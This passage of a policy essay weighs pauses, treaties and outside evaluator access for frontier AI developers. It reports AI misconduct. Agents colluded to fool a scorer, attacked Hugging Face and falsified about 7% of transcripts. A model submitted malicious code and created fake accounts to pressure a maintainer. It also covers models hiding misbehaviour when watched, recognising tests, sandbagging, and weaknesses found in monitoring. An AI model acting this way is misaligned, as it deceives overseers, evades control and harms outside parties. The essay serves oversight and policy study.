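| OpenAI, November | Safety standards that developers share, with the states involved left open | No specific law | No lasting limit |

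### Why slow down now, and why not stop?

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing in 2026. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because models increasingly help build the next generation. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which showed what a large group of agents can do when it pursues a goal nobody gave it. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar flaws could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

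Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models have the faults that researchers need to understand, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

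Amodei nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Those who want a halt disagree most about how long the safety work will take. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would have American companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

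Amodei's own figures partly support this reply. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, yet he hopes for an extra year or two. Unless export controls widened the gap, a slowdown of that length would use up the lead before it ended. Amodei's September plan deals with this by including China in its last step, but the November outline concentrates on American law and includes little about international coordination.

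Lifland has also estimated how much time the new measures would gain, using a model of how AI speeds up its own development. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

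Under the same forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimate for the legal wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Nobody has tested such forecasts against a real slowdown, but even if this one is too low by a factor of three, the legal wait would delay the full automation of AI research by six months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

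Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the measures. Anthropic says its example draws other companies into a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz argues that it also draws them into a faster race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's own safety standard remains woefully inadequate. Mowshowitz nonetheless supports several of the proposed rules, as Lifland does. Supporters of a halt can accept embedded evaluators and waiting periods as a beginning, but they disagree with Amodei about whether such measures are nearly enough.

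A halt needs a single limit on training compute, and the MIRI agreement sets it low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. Conditions can instead depend on what auditors find in each model, so harmless large models could proceed, and auditors may catch a dangerous small one if the threshold for audits is low enough. But auditors can only examine a model that is at least partly trained, and thieves could already steal its weights. Conditions work best if dangerous abilities emerge gradually enough for auditors to see warning signs before the model becomes dangerous.

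### OpenAI's suspension of training

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an agent under test reached the internet. This was its second pause that year, and OpenAI says it set the company back against competitors. The pause shows that a company can interrupt its most important work at short notice, even when it expects to lose ground.

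OpenAI used part of the time to write down what should happen before such training continues. On 28 September it published initial guidelines on technical safeguards, running training operations, and investigating incidents in which models pursue unintended goals. It described full safety cases as something to work towards, and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard in AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In October it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

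OpenAI's earlier pause, in August, shows the weakness of this arrangement. Kahn reports that the security improvements the company made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. Both times, OpenAI itself decided what counted as a repair, and at least once it was wrong. An outside auditor might have made the same mistake, but would not have been losing ground to competitors while deciding.

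According to Scientific American, Anthropic floated a "global coordination mechanism" for a coordinated pause, modelled loosely on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not believe that the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

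OpenAI's suspension met neither requirement. It did not oblige any other company to stop, and it did not test a way for a rival, let alone a foreign government, to confirm that the chips were not training. It also lasted only eleven days. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that pauses for that long loses part of its position but probably not all of it. The suspension is evidence against the claim that competition makes any unilateral slowing impossible, but it provides almost no evidence that companies would accept a six-month pause, or one prompted by a fault in another company's model.

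### Who decides when a limit can rise?

Every limit on training raises the question of when to lift it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this for a cap on training compute like MIRI's, signed by China and the members of NATO. Raising the cap in stages would turn a halt into conditional training. The paper calls a requirement for each increase a "relaxation condition", and judges such conditions by four properties:

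- accuracy, meaning that the condition is met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies try hard to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it;
- verifiability, meaning that all parties can tell whether it has been met;
- sovereignty, meaning that a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes;
- precedent, meaning that similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

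Finke ranks accuracy highest, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades seven options.

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparing for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A period without harm from AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One AI project shared by all members | Medium | Low | High | Low |
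| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| An end date set in advance | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member's right to leave in exceptional circumstances | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| A new body writes the conditions later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A period without harm seems to deserve less than its medium grade for accuracy. As Finke acknowledges, years without an accident among restricted models would be weak evidence about much stronger ones. Someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could also cause an incident on purpose. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but unrelated to safety, and companies that expected the restrictions to lapse could spend the waiting time preparing to expand.

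Progress in preparedness comes closest to measuring whether training can safely continue. States could ask a council of experts whether the risk had fallen enough, or require solutions to a list of research problems. They could also require a model to withstand determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours on one system, and none of them got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A state that had raised its limit after the paid test would have relied on honest but misleading evidence.

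Because nobody can yet write reliable conditions, Finke recommends that states limit training for five years and use that time to set up an organisation to propose them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties would then vote on them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The model for this is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which states agreed to study the problem before they settled on measures. AI develops much faster, so an AI treaty would impose restrictions first and use research to determine how to relax them. Older arms treaties are less useful as models because none of the agreements Finke surveyed sets criteria for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. Most deal with a state that wants to leave early, as the United States did when it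 withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

A party to Finke's agreement could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as the rise of a serious competitor outside the agreement. Finke chose four months because the fastest builders of a frontier data centre needed about that long, so a member should have time to respond before the outsider overtook it. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside state could build frontier AI.

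The weak point of Finke's proposal is that the agreement ends after five years unless the parties consent to extend it. A government that wanted to resume unrestricted training could therefore reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Under the MIRI agreement, the halt continues by default, and one of the two leading powers can keep it in place forever. States will prefer MIRI's default if they fear AI more than each other, and Finke's if they fear being trapped.

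### One pause from beginning to end

The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale whenever auditors stop a single training run. Suppose the safety institutes have set the treaty threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and an American company declares a run of 10^26 FLOP, much of it reinforcement learning. The company's 32,000 chips complete about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the run will take about ninety days and pass the threshold on the tenth. The American institute has scheduled a check at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, near the end of the fourth week.

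At that check, the auditors give the partly trained model a task in a sealed environment. It looks for a route to the internet in 40 of 1,000 trials, but in only 5 of 1,000 when the instructions mention that staff are watching. The auditors conclude that the model misbehaves and hides it. The institute judges the risk unacceptable, and the American government orders the company to stop.

The company can easily stop training without losing work by saving the current weights, but this leaves its chips idle. If each chip would rent for $2 an hour, the pause costs about $1.5 million a day in computing alone. The company could rent the chips out or run older models on them, since the order covers only this model's training.

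However, the company has to train the model further to repair it, so the order can't ban all training. It must allow some training and forbid the rest, and auditors must be able to tell the two apart. Testing must also continue. OpenAI suspended evaluation as well as training in September because the tests themselves had become dangerous, but a company can't show that a repair has worked without running the model.

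Suppose the company reports success after five weeks. If it trained the model on the original test, it may only have taught the model to behave well on that test. The auditors therefore write new tests, run 1,000 trials and see no attempt to reach the internet. That result gives 95% confidence that the true rate of attempts is below about 3 in 1,000. A model that carried out a million tasks a day could still make about 3,000 attempts daily. This bound holds only if the model behaves the same way when it can tell that it is being tested, and the first audit gave reason to doubt that.

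Someone must make a decision based on that evidence. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the American institute would decide, but Scholefield and colleagues set no deadline and no procedure for a restart. Under Amodei's outline, a federal agency would follow an administrative process that the company could presumably challenge. OpenAI's proposal does not name a decision-maker.

Meanwhile a Chinese company that passed its own audit has kept training for five weeks. A halt would have stopped both companies, whereas conditions stop only the one with the known fault. This is fair, but it rewards a developer or government that looks less carefully for faults. Each day the American institute withholds approval puts its own country at a disadvantage, and Chinese officials have to trust that the approval was honest. Requiring a Chinese signature as well would remove that doubt, but it would also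 let China prolong the pause for its own advantage.

Before any run begins, the institutes could reduce both temptations by agreeing on how many new tests a repaired model must pass, who will write them and how long the decision may take. They could not agree on the tests themselves in advance, because nobody would know which fault to look for until an auditor found it.

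## The case for giving outside scientists access to developers

An institute that must decide whether a paused company may resume training needs to know what the company knows. The company holds the training records, test results, logs of what its staff do with unreleased models, and records of internal debates about how to interpret this evidence. Advocates of access want outside scientists to see this material, whether or not a treaty also limits training.

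Outside access is useful even if companies don't lie, because a developer with an ambiguous result has rivals close behind and investors to satisfy, which give it reasons to prefer the milder reading. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was defensible but firmer than the private one, and nobody could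 have noticed the difference without reading both.

Advocates also argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model can do harm before its release, as METR warned in 2025. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that such tests miss much of the risk, which depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. It also warns that a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

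The model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face, for example, was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A rule requiring tests before release would never have applied to it. However, OpenAI's own staff had every kind of access to the prototype, and their safeguards still failed. Outside scientists would help most where a company has evidence of a problem but misreads it, and less where nobody has thought to look for one.

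### What each level of access can reveal

Access can range from using a public chat window to working in the developer's office. Anyone can question a public model, which is enough to measure many of its skills and collect examples of its failures. But when the model refuses to answer, a scientist can't tell whether it could have produced dangerous information.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of the company's Mythos 5 model with the safeguards removed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts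 to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real harm.

The institute learned something important about the model, but it had also run a powerful system without safeguards and with internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. Each additional organisation with this level of access adds to the risk of such an accident. Developers can reduce that risk by having evaluators work on site, as OpenAI's assessors do in a secure environment at the company. However, the company then controls the environment in which outsiders examine its model.

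Testing without safeguards still shows only what the model does as it stands, but someone who stole the weights could train it further. A scientist with permission to retrain the model can estimate what a thief would gain, and can sometimes bring out an ability that the model conceals by doing badly on purpose. However, the retrained model's behaviour is weak evidence of what the original would do unprompted. A failed attempt to bring out an ability also does not prove that the ability is missing, because someone with better data might succeed.

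With the weights, a scientist can also study the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers the network computes as it works. Researchers can partly translate these numbers into concepts, and so detect considerations that never appear in the model's output. They can also suppress a pattern in the numbers and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Because the translation is incomplete, a model could be deceptive even if researchers find no sign of it.

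Weights are also the main target for thieves, who target the people who evaluate models too. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, thieves stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. These attacks are a strong argument against sending copies of weights to small nonprofits, but a much weaker one against letting scientists work on the developer's own machines.

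Training records show how a model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier joint work with OpenAI that found models can change their priorities during reinforcement learning. They increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leadership says it wants. A test of the final version might reveal that preference but could not show when it arose or which part of the training encouraged it.

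A scientist can't learn from any of this whether the company follows its own rules without also talking to staff and reading internal messages. For a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems nobody can fully trust, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to METR, they found several new weaknesses, and a METR employee had found others at Anthropic in March. Testers who examined only the models would have missed these flaws, which were in the surrounding systems. Interviews are limited too, because employees can answer only the questions they are asked and may fear for their jobs if they say more.

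### Six days inside OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning.

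OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while it tested their hacking skills. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and used it to plan how to fool the automatic scorer. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own results to gain information for the group. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible.

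Hugging Face could see an attack on its servers, but only someone with OpenAI's records could count the agents behind it and read why they joined. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Even a scientist with access to all of a company's records may therefore be reading an account that a model has altered, and the 7% figure includes only the alterations METR caught.

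OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine. It left out its own investigation, its plans for repair and earlier incidents during training. Some of the agents' communication was missing from the datasets. There was also so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader dataset. This improved the report, but a less cooperative company could have refused.

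OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so they paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A university group would struggle to pay that much, but it is a small sum for a developer. One day's rent for the 32,000 chips in the earlier example of a paused training run would be almost four times as much.

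An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on developers' goodwill. METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that its investigators worried their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although METR stands by its conclusions.

### Models that suspect a test

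An alignment evaluation puts a model in situations where it could deceive people, sabotage work or break rules, and records what it does. The results are useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's testing before release, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute conclude that many of the properties that help people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

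The 96% figure measures suspicion, and a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test during most of its ordinary work, suspicion would barely distinguish that work from the tests, and its good behaviour in tests might well carry over. If it suspected a test only when there was one, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests. More tests of the same kind can't show which is true.

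Anthropic's own measurements come closer to an answer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from the company's automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that recognised a test might become more careful, or might break a rule because it thought nothing real was at stake.

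Scientists with deeper access could investigate whether a model behaves safely only because it suspects a test. They could use the weights to suppress the internal pattern that represents being tested, then rerun the same scenario. They could also use logs of the company's internal use to check how often the model suspects a test during real work. Suppressing one pattern may disturb others, and ordinary work contains few chances to do something catastrophic, but both methods would still reveal more than another hundred tests that the model recognizes as tests.

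### How present arrangements work

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so the company wants outsiders to study the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

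OpenAI followed in November with narrower terms. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will look at whether training rewards this behavior, tests can bring it out, it happens during internal use, and anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR and Goodfire are the other two assessors.

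Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of company pledges. The restrictions matter because an employee who notices something odd can follow it into another team's work, while an assessor with an agreed scope may have to ask the company to widen it.

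On 5 May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and officials from across government can take part.

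| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | US agreements of May 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | The US government, which uses its own staff | The UK government, which uses its own staff |
| What evaluators see | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's risk team does | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards or none | Models before release, in some tests without safeguards |
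| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | The announcement includes no promise to publish results | The institute publishes its own reports |
| Who pays | Not Anthropic: METR's policy is to take no fee for independent assessments | METR takes no fee; OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest | The US government | The UK government |

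Government testers depend least on developers for money, but the American agreements focus on national security and on models rather than on how companies behave. METR's team at Anthropic sees far more of the company. All these arrangements rely on the developer's consent.

#### When the company pays

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, the consulting firm. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. It also says that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though it says pooled or government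 money would be better.

A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in or depend on a company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the contract, but the people who run its evaluation business still have a reason to keep the client happy.

METR avoids that problem by raising money elsewhere, with commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff for the task, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

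The last of these objections most weakens the comparison with banking, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The social ties are harder to avoid, because few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked with or lived among the people who build them. Choosing from a wider pool of evaluators would help more than requiring each one to have no ties to the industry.

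#### When the company redacts

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first detailed findings on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report freely states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove details that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

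Anthropic's reason for withholding the full report is hard to dismiss, because publishing a guide to how one company uses AI to accelerate AI research could help others do the same. But without the report, readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. Byrne (2026), who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company refused on 4 December. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would keep the details from competitors, so Anthropic's answer should show whether it objects only to publication or also to scrutiny by a legislature.

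Cotra (2026), one of METR's own investigators, doubts that trusted verdicts are enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to audit a company the way an accountant does, by checking figures against settled rules. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on the available tests only because training taught it to. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence and argue about it.

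If Cotra is right, even an honest evaluator with complete access can offer only an informed opinion as long as the evidence stays private. That opinion is useful, especially from someone the company does not employ, but it is a poor basis for a treaty that requires one state to accept another's assurances.

### Contracted evaluators and independent scientists

All the outside teams described so far are contracted evaluators, meaning they work under terms agreed with the developer, whether or not it pays them. An independent scientist chooses what to study, even if the company finds the question pointless or embarrassing, and publishes the answer.

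Present schemes offer independent scientists very little. OpenAI describes some of its earlier outside testing as open-ended because the teams used their own methods to assess a particular ability, but OpenAI coordinated who took part and which areas of risk they covered. At OpenAI, Apollo Research is pursuing a question it has studied for years, though within a scope the company agreed to. METR's team at Anthropic probably comes closest to independence, because it has broad access and the company can't veto its reports. But Anthropic selected METR and is choosing its other evaluators too. None of these arrangements, as announced, lets a university scientist apply with their own question.

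METR also works at both companies, so a flaw in its methods may lead to the same mistake in its findings about two of the leading developers. Someone who thinks METR is measuring the wrong thing doesn't have the access needed to show it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. In practice, a second team can repeat a test only if it has access too.

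If developers opened up to hundreds of scientists, more people would know secrets worth stealing, and engineers would spend more time answering questions. These are stronger objections to giving access to weights and internal messages than to letting a qualified scientist run experiments on an unreleased model on the developer's computers, without being able to copy it. Developers could let many scientists run such experiments and reserve the deepest access for a few.

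Incidents could also trigger outside access. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies systematically record cases in which agents clearly violate what people intended, and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, The Decoder reports. A binding version would give outsiders access when something had gone wrong, rather than when a company chose to admit them. Someone other than the company would still need to decide which incidents were serious.

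### What the international scientific panels can see

Two international groups already bring together scientists whom no developer selected, but neither has a right to enter a company. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their task is to assess existing research and report every year, but they can't demand a company's records or insist on testing an unreleased model.

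The *International AI Safety Report* has the same limit. Its experts review the available evidence for governments but have no legal power to obtain more. Both groups would have learned about the 1,200 agents at OpenAI as everyone else did, from a report that OpenAI had been free to redact. They are good at weighing what others have found, but their evidence will be incomplete if the most important evidence about AI stays inside companies.

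### What a treaty right of access would have to specify

A treaty could give outside scientists a right to access that developers now grant at their discretion. But a clause promising only "access for independent scientists" would achieve little, because developers and governments could satisfy it with a guided tour.

Someone other than the developer has to approve the scientists. The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a partial model. It lets researchers apply to a national regulator for data from very large online platforms. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Leaked model weights could do more damage than most leaked platform data, so an AI treaty would need stricter security checks. Governments might abuse those checks to keep out critics, which is a reason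 to let rejected applicants appeal to an international body.

The treaty would have to specify the levels of access and the stages of development it covers. A right to examine "models before release" would exclude the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, and any right limited to models would exclude OpenAI's monitoring, in which METR and Redwood Research found flaws. Scientists would also need permission to follow unexpected leads, perhaps after telling the company but without its consent.

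Scientists could publish by default, but the developer would have a fixed period, say 30 days, to object to specific passages. An independent referee would settle any disagreement. If the referee removed anything, the scientists should still be able to say so, and to say whether their conclusions depended on it. METR has this right at Anthropic, and Apollo Research considers its right to explain the limits on its work essential to its agreement with OpenAI.

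Some findings will be too dangerous to publish, and a treaty should specify who receives them instead. The full findings could go to a safety institute, a parliamentary committee or the treaty's own technical body, with penalties for leaks. Otherwise, a developer could hide the most alarming evidence by correctly arguing that it was sensitive.

Employees who speak to scientists need protection from dismissal and lawsuits. The scientists need protection too, because a company can punish them by not inviting them back. The investigators at OpenAI felt pressure to protect their future access, and no ban on payment could remove that pressure. It would help to appoint scientists for fixed terms, which a developer could end early only for misconduct that a referee had confirmed, and to assign them to companies from a common pool.

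A treaty could reserve places for scientists from countries without frontier developers, following the UN panel's limit on members from any one country. People in these countries would share the consequences of a disaster, but their governments have no company to regulate and no institute with a model to test. Classified testing of the kind the American agreements allow would still exclude most foreigners. Inspectors from a rival state also raise concerns about espionage, but a scientist from Kenya or Uruguay who works on the developer's own machines should be easier to accept.

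These scientists would also need funding. Placing six people at each of ten developers, at an assumed $500,000 a year per person including equipment, would cost $30 million a year, less than half of what METR raised in six months. Developers could pay that into a common fund, which would fit Anthropic's stated preference for pooled funding and stop any company from choosing whom it supports. Finding enough qualified people would be harder. A country without a developer has few places to learn how to evaluate a frontier model, so its scientists might need a year or two of training at an institute such as Britain's before they could make much use of a reserved place.

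## The case against a binding treaty

Even a treaty that only required developers to give outside scientists access would need the consent of the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and its government has rejected global rules. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the India AI Impact Summit that countries should pursue "real AI sovereignty" instead of global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration similarly emphasized "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, which contrasts the declaration with the Bletchley Declaration's focus on safety.

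Opponents of a treaty have different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Some want fewer rules for developers, while others want stricter rules than the companies have offered.

### The cost of delay

President Trump vowed in September not to "stifle" AI, which he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The argument behind such vows is that a treaty would make people who are sick or poor now wait longer for cures and growth, in order to avoid a danger whose probability nobody has measured.

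Roughly 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a ten-year halt could result in up to 6 million preventable deaths. A 90-day wait would result in about 150,000 if it delayed every benefit by the same length of time. If AI could also add one percentage point to annual growth, the world economy would be almost 10% smaller after a ten-year halt than it might have been without one.

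Supporters of a halt can do the same arithmetic. With about 8 billion people alive, a treaty that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would save an expected 80 million lives, more than ten times the number lost because of the halt. Opponents can reply that the 10% is a guess, and that multiplying 8 billion by a guess can justify almost any sacrifice, but the one death in a hundred is also a guess. The result depends most on how much of the danger a treaty would remove. If a secret project went ahead anyway, the halt might save nobody and still cause the 6 million deaths.

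The proposals also differ greatly in how much they would hold back the benefits of AI. The MIRI agreement would leave existing models in use and could permit large training runs for medicine, so patients would lose only part of the benefit. Letting outside scientists into a company would cause almost no delay.

Uncertainty about the danger is a better argument against a long halt than against inspection. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept that experts disagree about which risks will appear, when, and how to measure them. They conclude that regulation should, at least for now, mainly help the public and policymakers find out. Someone who opposes a treaty because there is too little evidence therefore has a reason to want outsiders to collect more.

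### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies can gain from strict rules because the cost of compliance often depends little on a company's size. An audit that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $50 million one. If the leading companies also help to write the rules, they can make their existing practices mandatory for everyone.

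Dave Karpf, a political scientist who wants more regulation of AI companies, raises a suspicion similar to Sacks's. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that every part of Amodei's September plan would benefit Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public. According to Basu, the company's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

A halt could entrench the leading companies even more than an audit rule would. Under the MIRI agreement, companies could keep selling the models they had already trained, while no newcomer could train a better one. The leaders would lose their future products but face no new competitor at the top of the market until the halt ended.

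The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Amodei would apply the rules only at or near the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger based on a company's annual spending on AI research or compute, which would affect perhaps five to ten American firms. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost at least $100 million in compute to train. Such exemptions protect start-ups only until they grow large enough to compete with the leaders, when they face the full cost of compliance at once. The exemptions also don't help newcomers under a halt on training, which blocks them regardless of their funding.

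Sacks's charge of regulatory capture applies to the voluntary alternative too, because a company can capture a voluntary scheme by deciding what it volunteers to do. The White House also reviewed its draft rules for testing new models with the companies in private, and published no text that a smaller competitor or a consumer group could criticise.

### Companies that set their own pace

Karpf mainly objects to letting companies decide how fast AI should advance. He believes Amodei's fears are sincere but notes that they were not strong enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. A company can drop a voluntary limit that begins to hurt it, and Karpf expects Anthropic to do so.

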